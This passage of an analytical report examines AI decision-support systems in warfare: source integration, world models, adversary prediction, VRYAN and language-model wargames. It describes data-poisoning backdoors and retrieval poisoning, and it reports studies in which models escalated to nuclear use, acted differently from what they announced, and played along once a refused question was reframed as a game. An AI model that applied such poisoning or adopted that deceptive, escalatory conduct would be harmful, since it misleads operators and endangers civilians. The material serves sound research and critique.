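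The two failures need different remedies. At Minab, a correct observation never reached the people who needed it, so connecting more databases would have helped. With the ship, software or an analyst combined sources that perhaps didn't belong together, and more sources might only have made the false report more convincing.

### More sources and more planted data

Connecting more sources also gives an enemy more places to plant false information. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that a decision-support system becomes both more useful and more exposed as it holds more data, especially when it mixes military data with commercial and public material.

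An enemy can corrupt a model's training data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes on text that included a small number of doctored documents. About 250, few enough for one person to write, were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase, and the number did not rise with model size. Gibberish is harmless and easy to notice, and a subtler effect might be harder to achieve.

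An enemy can also attack retrieval, which requires no access to the training. *PoisonedRAG* reported in 2024 that five planted texts, written for a particular question and placed among millions of others, produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must* describes the result as poisoned information becoming "operational knowledge". For Building 14, an enemy could post a few false reports that the workshop had become a clinic, or that a clinic had become a workshop.

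Propagandists can also poison training data through sheer volume. CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* reports that a Russian disinformation network published more than six million coordinated articles in one year, and argues that training leads models to treat frequently repeated claims as credible. A planner may never see any of these articles and still be affected by them. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, stresses that ordinary propaganda works only if people read it, whereas poisoned data can affect them through a tool that has already absorbed it. Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* points out that civilian and military users share and reuse the same datasets, so an attack on a targeting system could end up harming a relief agency.

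The experiments show that such attacks can work, at least under laboratory conditions, but it is not known how far they have affected armed forces. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems.

The risk depends on how a system combines its sources. Suppose it has 179 of them, as Central Command's version of Maven did in 2024, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of carrying planted material on a given question. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁹, or about 83 per cent. If any one source can change the answer, adding sources makes the system easier to fool. If the system requires two independent sources to agree, an enemy has to corrupt both with the same story, and a larger choice of sources makes checking easier. But a program can apply that rule only if it has a record of where each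 item came from, because fifty websites that copy one article should count as one source. Under the revised American targeting doctrine, AI is expected to corroborate data by comparing it across platforms, which will work well only if the platforms are independent.

### What secrecy keeps apart

Security classification restricts how much information anyone can combine. Agencies keep secret material on separate networks, and within those networks they limit many reports to people who need them for their work. A model trained on such reports may reproduce parts of them for anyone who asks the right question, so an agency can't safely give it to everyone. Retrieval is easier to control, because a program can, before each search, remove the documents that the user isn't allowed to see.

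Limiting a system to the files its user is cleared to read protects secrets but can change the answer. Two planners who ask about the same building may get different results, and the one with the lower clearance may be told there is no contrary evidence when it is in a file she can't open. A notice that restricted material exists would help her, but for some sources even the notice would reveal too much. Combining facts that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret, so that the summary needs a higher classification than any fact in it and can no longer go to the unit that asked for it.

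Public information has the opposite problem, because a secure network usually has no live connection to the web. Checking a target on a public map site would also show the site's owner, and perhaps others, which buildings interest the military. The agency can avoid this by regularly copying the whole map onto the secure network, where each copy also needs a date. Moving public data in is much easier than moving secret data out.

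## World models and the prediction of consequences

A complete, current record of Building 14 would tell a planner what is in the building today. It would not tell her who will be inside at noon, or how long a nearby clinic would have water if a bomb cut the power to its pumps. For that she needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will change. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it as any good approximation of

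p(next state | state, action)

A world model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action taken. A state describes everything relevant, such as where the vehicles are, how much fuel they have and who is indoors. Waiting counts as an action. To look further ahead, a program feeds each predicted state back into the model and predicts again. Engineers call this a rollout.

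Many researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together among the things called world models. Under the stricter definition, a map of current positions like the one in Maven is not a world model, because it predicts nothing. A hand-built simulator does predict, but it uses rules that people wrote, such as how fast a tank column drives on a dirt road, and it leaves out whatever they forgot. Researchers usually reserve the term for models that a program has learned from data.

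A causal model also records what causes what. Suppose the lights are on at an enemy headquarters whenever its car park is full. A world model trained on months of such nights could predict both well. If a strike then cut the power, a model that had learned only that lights and cars go together might wrongly predict an empty car park. Richens and colleagues point out that a system can pursue its goals perfectly in familiar surroundings without having learned which of two things that change together causes the other, but it must learn this to adapt when its surroundings change.

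### Strike now or wait

Suppose that at ten in the morning analysts have confirmed that a missile launcher beside a street market is real. The commander can strike now or wait until the market closes at two. His software predicts that a strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and would kill an average of six civilians at ten, or one at two. It also predicts a 30 per cent chance that the launcher will have left by two. These figures are invented.

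| | Strike at ten | Wait, and strike at two if it is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying the launcher | 0.90 | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 |
| Expected civilian deaths from the strike | 6 | 0.70 × 1 = 0.7 |

The image detector showed only that there is a launcher. Every number in the table is a prediction, and the proportionality judgement uses the same numbers. To compare courses of action, the software has to run its world model once for each.

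"Why not wait?" is a "why this and not that?" question. If the software recommended striking at ten, a faithful answer might be that waiting cuts the chance of success from 90 to 63 per cent. The legal adviser could then ask where the software got its 30 per cent chance that the launcher leaves. If the true chance is only 5 per cent, waiting still gives an 86 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and spares about five people. The recommendation depends heavily on a figure that nobody could get from a picture of the launcher.

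### How errors build up

Some consequences appear only after many steps. If a strike cuts a power line, the pumps stop, the clinic's tank runs dry and the staff move their patients. If a model predicts each step correctly 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting n steps in a row right is 0.98ⁿ. That is about 67 per cent for 20 steps, 36 per cent for 50 and 13 per cent for 100.

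A world model's errors are rarely independent. After one mistake, the model is predicting from a state that doesn't exist, perhaps one unlike anything in its training data, so further mistakes become more likely. Other mistakes hardly matter. A model may predict the wrong road for a launcher but still correctly predict that the launcher will have left by two o'clock.

The usual way to keep prediction errors from building up is to make new observations. A robot that checks its camera after every small movement starts each prediction from a fresh observation, so its errors have little time to accumulate. A commander who waits can do the same by sending a drone over the market at noon. Once he has struck, new observations can correct the model but can't undo the strike. Long rollouts therefore matter most for irreversible decisions, where their errors are also hardest to correct in time.

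### Whether capable agents must have a world model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could act intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proved a theorem that limits this idea. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in a fixed order. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can set it goals and watch its choices can then work out the probability p of any transition in its environment, with an error of at most

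√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method resembles offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the agent is a supply drone that gets through a certain valley 70 per cent of the time. For different values of k, a researcher asks it to choose between getting through at most k times in its next 100 flights and getting through more than k times. It signals its choice with its first move, turning left for the first goal and right for the second. A competent agent turns right when k is small and left when k is large, and it switches at about 70. The researcher can therefore work out the probability from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

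With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 7.5 percentage points when p is 50 per cent. When p is 1 per cent, it allows an error of about 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and still treat an event with a 1 per cent chance as impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that such agents need not learn rare transitions. This is a serious gap in estimating civilian harm, because a 1 per cent chance that a school party is in the building may matter a great deal.

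The theorem has an exception for agents that pursue only goals they must reach with their very next action. Such an agent needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from it, even if it were perfect. Software that ranks tonight's targets by their immediate value could therefore do so very well without any model of what would happen next week.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. It also assumes that the agent does not choose at random and that every state can be reached from every other. War violates most of these assumptions, because enemies hide and change their methods, and deaths cannot be reversed.

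*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by extending the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and cannot see the whole state. Part of the proof relies on goals without a deadline, for which moving at random works as well as any other method. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if agents are penalised for taking too long, and commanders nearly always have deadlines.

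Another difficulty is that no real agent is good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent that decides from the current state alone will fail at some sufficiently long goal, however low a standard the tester sets. They propose certifying individual transitions instead, especially bottlenecks on which a whole task depends, such as logging in to a website. This seems more realistic, but their procedure compares the agent's implied probability with the true one, so the tester must already know the true probability. A tester can estimate it for a login by logging in many times and counting the failures, but can't repeatedly bomb the same bridge to estimate how a brigade will respond.

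Richens and colleagues tried their method on random artificial environments with 20 states and five actions. The models they recovered became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. An army could use the theorem to test a planning tool by giving it many either-or goals. If the tool's choices imply absurd probabilities, it is unlikely to be reliable over long plans. Sensible probabilities would be weaker evidence that the tool is reliable, because the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

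### Othello boards, taxi routes and orbits

Any world model in a language model has to form as a by-product of training on text. Researchers have looked for such world models in small networks of the same design, trained on subjects where the right answer is known.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained such a network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to propose legal moves almost every time. The researchers then trained small programs, called probes, which could tell from the network's internal signals which squares were empty and which player held the others. When they altered the signals for a square, the network proposed moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that it was keeping track of the game. But Richens and colleagues distinguish representations of a state, such as a board position, from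 models that predict what happens next. Othello also has only 64 squares, and its rules never change.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, describes a larger test using the streets of Manhattan. The researchers trained networks to predict a taxi's next turn from its origin, destination and earlier turns. The best network, trained on random routes, made legal turns 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its routes, they found streets running in physically impossible directions. Random errors alone could not explain this, because a map reconstructed from true routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one. The network's performance also fell sharply when the researchers forced the taxi off its chosen route three quarters of the time.

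Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal signals of the same network and came to a different conclusion. From these signals, they could identify 99.6 per cent of Manhattan's intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. To test whether the network had also learned how the streets connect, they activated the signal for one intersection, fed in a turn and checked which intersection's signal grew most. This was the correct next intersection 76.6 per cent of the time. The network also had an internal compass pointing towards the destination, and when the researchers fixed it to north, the taxi went north.

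By this account, the network had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping signals. On a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current position weakens. Another intersection's signal can then take over, and the network makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data and 5.4 per cent of one of the tests. Strengthening the correct signal made illegal turns much less likely.

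The taxi ends up driving at a wall under either account, but an engineer would need to know which is right. A network with a bad map probably needs better training data, while one that loses its place might only need a regular position report. The two papers also suggest how to test a planning tool. An army could ask it for a supply route, mark one bridge after another as closed, and check whether the new routes still use roads that exist. A tool that fails this test could still score well on ordinary routes.

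In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on ten million sequences of planets in orbit, and it learned to predict the planets' paths accurately. When they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its predictions implied a law of gravitation that made no sense. The network could continue familiar orbits without having learned the rule needed to predict unfamiliar ones. Military software could have the same weakness if it had learned how traffic flows past a market on ordinary days and then had to predict where people would run after an explosion.

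All three networks are far smaller and more specialised than the language models that armies use. A large model has been trained on physics textbooks and can reproduce Newton's law correctly, but may still not use it in a prediction. These experiments show that accurate predictions, a correct internal map and reliable use of that map can each occur without the others.

### World models trained on video

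Robotics researchers build world models deliberately, and their results show what is possible with plenty of data. Some train a network to generate the next frames of a video from the earlier frames and an action. Others train the network to predict in latent space, where it predicts an internal description of the next frame instead of its pixels. The network then does not have to guess unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

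In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe a latent-space model from Meta. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having it predict the description of the hidden parts. They then left that network unchanged and trained a smaller one on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and the arm's recorded movements. The smaller network learned to predict the description of the next frame from the current frame, the arm's position and its next movement.

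To plan, the program receives a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in its new place. It tries out hundreds of possible movements in the world model and measures

distance = | predicted description − description of the goal photograph |

The program keeps the movements that give the smallest distances, tries variations on them, and repeats this several times. Then the arm makes the first movement of the best plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the program plans again.

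In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and a box in 65 per cent. A rival system that had learned to imitate human operators succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. Each laboratory made only ten attempts per task, so these figures are rough. Assran and colleagues also ran the same kind of planning with Cosmos, a video generator from the chip company Nvidia. Cosmos never placed the cup correctly, and took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. The researchers helped V-JEPA 2 by moving the camera until they found a position that worked. They also supplied photographs of intermediate stages, because its predictions became less accurate further into the future.

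Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled up the approach to 8 billion parameters and 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. They found that prediction error falls with the amount of computation C used in training, according to

error = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

where A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results and E is the error that no amount of computation removes. Lower prediction error also went with more success in actual tasks. Larger models kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often dropped it. RoboJEPA can also plan from a single photograph of the final goal. A laboratory can use the formula to estimate how good a bigger model will be before paying for it. The formula describes robots handling objects, though, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers for battles.

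Changing how a model represents a scene can also greatly improve its performance. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents the scene as a set of separate objects and reports success in 86.1 per cent of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's model. On tasks that involved placing an object, Slot-JEPA succeeded in 76.7 per cent of attempts and V-JEPA 2.1 in none.

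V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA predict one future, not a probability for each of several. They learn by minimising the absolute difference between prediction and outcome. Suppose a single number in the description is 1 if the launcher has left and 0 if it has stayed, and launchers leave 30 per cent of the time. If the model always predicts g, its average error is

0.7g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.3 + 0.4g

This is smallest when g = 0, so the best strategy is always to predict that the launcher stays. That prediction omits the 30 per cent that the legal adviser asked about. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version that predicts a range of futures with probabilities, but according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers have so far checked it only in theory and on toy problems.

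Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a world model that generates video. From a written description, it creates a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) say in *Genie 3* that the scene stays largely consistent for several minutes and that the model can recall what it showed about a minute earlier. A user can also change the weather or add people by typing, so a software agent can be exposed to unexpected events. Google opened a prototype to paying American subscribers in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026).

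An army might use such a tool to train drones to fly through canyons or smoke, but the tool would be a poor guide to a particular town, where many people interact in places like a market street. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3 cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, runs for minutes instead of hours, and does not yet accurately model several independent agents interacting.

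### From CADET to Ender's Foundry

Armies wanted software that predicts battles long before these models existed. CADET, which the US Army and later DARPA funded between 1996 and 2002, turned a brigade commander's outline plan into a detailed schedule. It broke each task into smaller ones according to stored rules, assigned units and routes, and estimated fuel, ammunition and losses on both sides. After adding a task, it used further rules to work out the enemy's probable reaction and a response to it.

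In one test, nine serving officers graded plans for five scenarios without knowing whether people or CADET had produced them. The human plans had taken about 16 person-hours each. CADET needed less than two minutes of computing, plus about 20 minutes of checking and light editing by a retired officer. The average grades did not differ significantly, but with only five scenarios, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The grades reflect how sound the plans looked to experienced officers. Nobody fought the battles, so the test did not check whether CADET's estimates of losses were right.

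DARPA's Deep Green, a project of the late 2000s, was built around prediction. The commander sketched a plan on a screen, and a simulator called Blitzkrieg generated different ways it might unfold. A second program, Crystal Ball, estimated how likely and how useful each future was, and updated its picture of the battle as reports came in from the field. This design was sensible because it used new observations to correct the forecast. There appears to be no published test of how often the predicted futures came true.

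The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project called Ender's Foundry, which is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and connect it more closely with development and operations. The strategy's short description does not explain how anyone will check that the simulations are accurate.

Learned simulators could pick up effects that CADET's rules leave out, but they need examples, and there is no well-labelled video of brigades fighting each other on a scale close to 15,022 hours. Developers can train on the output of older simulators instead, but the new model will then mostly learn the older simulators' assumptions. Those assumptions would be harder to inspect in the new model than CADET's rules, which an officer who doubted them could ask to read.

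Armies could easily check many short-range predictions. If software gives each of 200 launchers a 30 per cent chance of leaving, about 60 should leave. But this tests only predictions about the actions commanders actually take. If they always strike at once, no one finds out which launchers would have stayed. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs an extreme case, an agent that always takes the same action and whose world model is exactly right about that action. The paper proves that watching this agent for ever would not reveal whether its model is right about the alternatives.

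Records of past delays would help, but if commanders have mostly waited when a launcher looked settled, the records will understate how often launchers leave. Better evidence might come from launchers that drones watched while no weapon was in range, because commanders had to wait whether or not those launchers looked settled.

### Whether a world model makes a system easier to explain

Launchbury hoped that a single model of how things come about would supply both the answer and the reason for it. Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University tested a similar idea after their experiment with the tank game. They suspected that people had struggled to form a coherent picture of the game's AI because it had no coherent model of the game.

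The researchers built an agent for the simplified StarCraft II battle that they later used to test their review method. Its learned model predicts the state of the game 30 seconds ahead for each combination of the two players' actions. The agent searches a tree of these predicted states before choosing what to buy, and people can look through part of the tree to see the outcomes it predicted. The researchers compared it with an agent that had no such model and whose "tree" showed only its immediate options. Eleven students assessed each agent; all had played strategy games, and none was an expert in AI. The researchers counted the statements about an agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations.

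| Statements that drew on an explanation | Agent without a world model | Agent with one |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 7 | 23 |
| Inferences about how the AI works | 9 | 16 |
| Reports of a flaw or of something confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |
| People who made at least one | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

These results are encouraging, but the experiment included only twenty-two people, and those who saw the full tree had more to talk about. The researchers counted statements without establishing whether the statements were correct, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone understood the agent better or would have made better decisions about when to use it.

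The stronger argument for explicit world models is that people can spot errors in their predictions. One student, for example, pointed out that the agent's forecast about enemy marines was wrong. The search tree is also a faithful explanation, because the agent chose its actions by searching it. However, the complete tree was too large to show, and its predictions came from an opaque neural network.

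Software with an explicit world model could answer "why not wait?" about the launcher beside the market by showing what it predicted would happen after a decision to wait, including the 30 per cent chance that the launcher would leave. Software that had only learned to recommend strikes would have no such prediction to show. Even with the prediction, the legal adviser might not learn why the figure was 30 per cent and not 5.

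## Predicting how an adversary will respond

The 30 per cent chance that the launcher would leave the market is a prediction about its crew. Software that makes such predictions needs an adversary model, the part of a world model that predicts what an opponent believes, wants and will do. Here the model would have to account for whether the crew knows about the drone overhead, whether the crew's orders are to fire today or keep the launcher safe, and what the crew expects the other side to do.

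Unlike a falling bomb, a launcher crew can react to a prediction about it. If the crew notices that the enemy waits for markets to close before striking, it can park beside a market every morning and drive off at half past one. The 30 per cent estimate might have been right when analysts calculated it from earlier launchers, then become wrong because commanders acted on it. The crew can also leave a dummy launcher under a net. If it tosses a coin to choose between two roads, no model can predict the road correctly more than half the time on average.

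Engineers can also test a bomb hundreds of times, but a government may have to judge only a few times in a generation whether a rival is about to attack.

### What a mobilisation signal is worth

Suppose a neighbouring state's army is gathering near the border. Analysts put the chance that it is preparing an attack at 10 per cent, and otherwise it is holding an exercise. Then the army calls up its reservists. The analysts believe that this happens before 80 per cent of attacks and in 30 per cent of exercises. Bayes' rule gives the new chance of an attack:

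(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 0.23

In 1,000 such situations there would be 100 attacks, 80 of them with a call-up, and 900 exercises, 270 of them with a call-up. So 80 of the 350 call-ups would precede an attack. Seeing a call-up raises the probability of an attack from 10% to about 23%, but an exercise is still much more likely.

If 70 per cent of exercises include a call-up, the same calculation gives 0.08 / 0.71, or about 11 per cent, so seeing a call-up barely changes the analysts' estimate. The neighbour can make call-ups less informative by calling up reservists every spring until nobody worries about it, much as Egypt did with its repeated exercises before it attacked Israel in 1973.

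More signals help only if they are independent. Suppose the army also cancels leave and moves fuel forward, and each of these is as informative as the call-up. A program that treats all three as independent will raise its estimate of the chance of an attack from 10 to 68 per cent. But if a single order to hold a large exercise produces all three, together they provide little more information than one, and the estimate should still be close to 23 per cent.

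The prior matters just as much, as it did with the few launchers among thousands of lorries. If the prior is 1 per cent, the call-up raises the chance of an attack to only 2.6 per cent. Few states have fought their neighbours often enough for anyone to know which prior is right.

### The Soviet computer model

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, built a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack. It was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Much of what is publicly known about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, got the review released in 2015 after a twelve-year effort (Jones, Blanton and Harper, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, 2015).

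According to the review, VRYAN held 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data, and about 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. It set American power at 100 and calculated Soviet power on the same scale. The KGB thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at a score of 60, though it preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it had fallen below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

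The score measured strength, but the danger depended on what the Americans intended to do with theirs. KGB analysts assumed that a decisively superior United States might be inclined to attack. If that assumption was wrong, the warning could be wrong even when the score was calculated correctly. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, which was at least some evidence against the assumption. The weights were also doubtful, since they reportedly reflected what the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War, and the size of the labour force matters less in a war that missiles could decide in an hour.

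In November 1983, weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, and messages simulated moving forces through the stages of alert. The more realistic an exercise is, the harder it is for an observer to tell it from preparation for war. The Soviets put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, decided against raising the alert of Western forces in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". A matching alert would have given the Soviets more of the signs of attack they were looking for.

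How much VRYAN contributed to the scare is disputed. The Board found VRYAN's influence on Soviet leaders unclear and saw no evidence that it was tied to military plans. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues from East German secret police files that the project began in 1979 as a trial of computers in intelligence analysis, did not start operating until 1984 and may never have worked fully. If so, it could not have reported an attack during Able Archer.

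One of those files, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), supports Colom Piella on the dates. It records that the KGB set up its special division for the problem only in July 1984 and was still revising its list of warning signs that August. But he also concludes that there was no nuclear crisis in 1983, which doesn't follow. Soviet leaders could have been frightened without a computer's help, and he accepts that some Soviet military movements during the exercise remain unexplained. Other documents from the National Security Archive suggest that some leaders may have exaggerated their fear to stop new American missiles from reaching Europe. The safest conclusion is that at least some of the fear was real, and that VRYAN may have reinforced it but probably did not cause it.

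Wolf's note also shows that the KGB understood the statistical problem. Its representative, Major General Shapkin, warned against being misled by the number of Western measures and wanted the list to include only steps that were indispensable for a surprise attack. The absence of an indispensable step rules out an attack, but seeing one proves much less because an exercise may include the same step.

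The Americans also had a poor model of their adversary. Intelligence estimates in 1984 said confidently that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war and that their statements to the contrary were propaganda. The Board blamed this partly on mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent thinks as you do. American analysts knew their country would not start a nuclear war and assumed the Soviets knew it as well.

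The Board wanted estimates on such important questions to give each major interpretation two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Even if analysts in 1983 had thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that the Soviet fear was genuine, there would still have been good reason to make the exercise less realistic, because doing so would have had little downside and a mistake could have led to nuclear war. Decision-support software could easily present its forecasts in this form, which would be more useful than naming only the most likely explanation.

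### The first experiments with language models

VRYAN's designers had to choose each factor and weight, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of writing about history and strategy and can forecast an opponent's next move on request. Researchers have mostly studied this by having models play the role of governments in fictional crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the further training for safety and helpfulness. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight fictional nations for 14 turns. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and wrote private reasons before acting. Another language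 model described the consequences.

All five models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Some produced justifications for this based on deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better under the same rules.

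*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared national security experts with players simulated by language models in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The experts and simulated players agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the simulated players were depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or only state the team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange.

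The simulations could not account for players' backgrounds and personal preferences, which was the most serious problem for predicting an adversary. An analyst who asked how a cautious leader and a reckless one would respond to a blockade might get much the same answer for both.

In some tests, models recommend an action instead of playing a whole game. The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark of 2025 tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. If that bias carries over into forecasts, it would make a Western planner's opponents look less aggressive than they are.

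### Payne's nuclear crises

The most detailed experiment so far is in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself. Nine games were open-ended with a 40-turn limit, and the scenarios for the other twelve set a deadline.

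On each turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next action. Then they announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. They had 30 options, described only in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a hidden value, such as 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a player's choice with something more extreme, and only that player knew it was an accident.

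| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | Twice, both by accident | Once, by choice |
| Average forecast error, no deadline | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |

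At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games against another model and lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it was far more aggressive and won most. Payne suspects that its training to avoid harmful answers set a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. He also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different stories, which may explain some of the change.

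In the experiment's open-ended games, players' forecasts of their opponents' moves were fairly accurate, because players mostly kept doing what they had been doing. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini cited this history and forecast a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

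An average error can hide such a failure. Suppose a forecaster is exactly right on 18 turns and wrong by 600 points on the nineteenth. Its average error is 600 / 19, or about 32 points, much lower than any model's in the table. A buyer comparing planning tools by this figure might choose one that missed the only move that mattered.

### What the written reasoning adds

Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words explaining their assessments. In the game just described, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive and wrote that its own nuclear superiority would deter GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons. The prediction alone would not have revealed that assumption. An analyst who read the explanation could have asked, before the forecast failed, whether GPT-5.2 still had anything to lose with one turn left.

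The reasoning also showed mirror-imaging, a mistake similar to the one the American analysts of 1984 made. Claude's actions often went further than its announcements, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to Claude's poor judgement or weak control over its own escalation. According to Payne, Claude was exceeding its announcements deliberately, and GPT-5.2 had failed to consider that an opponent might value consistency less than it did.

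But a model's forecast did not always account for a danger it had mentioned. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat, and all-out war followed. Payne counts this as a failure to act on a risk the model had identified. That may be too harsh, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which is close to a threat, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

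The written reasons may also differ from those that produced the forecast, as the experiments with hints showed. An analyst could check by replacing the opponent's 18 turns of restraint with 18 turns of broken promises and seeing whether Gemini's forecast changes.

### Invented crises and real governments

One common objection is that the games are too artificial. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) has nine models compete for an invented resource called "oranium". Only the model's own side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game, so a high launch rate would partly reflect the rules. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

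Payne replies that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. He sees the games as a way to explore how crises develop, provided that researchers first establish where the models do and don't reason like people. This is a fair defence of the research, but it means the results are not yet forecasts of what a government would do.

Another objection is that small changes to the prompt can alter the outcome. The oranium experiment varies only the language of the prompt, and its title is advice to ask in Japanese to avoid a nuclear recommendation. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that details of their prompts probably affected their models' behaviour, but reply that real users would also give a model goals and historical background, so similar risks could arise in practice. That is a good reason to worry about a model that gives advice, but it doesn't make the model better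 at judging an opponent, whose intentions don't depend on how an analyst words her question. She should at least ask in several ways and treat widely differing answers as a sign that the model's prediction is unreliable.

The objection that wargames lack real stakes is harder to answer. Human players don't risk their lives either, but they know what fear is and may imagine the consequences. Payne suggests that human reluctance to use nuclear weapons may rest partly on horror, which the models may not share. He also points out that the historical record is short, so the human taboo against using them may be weaker than it looks.

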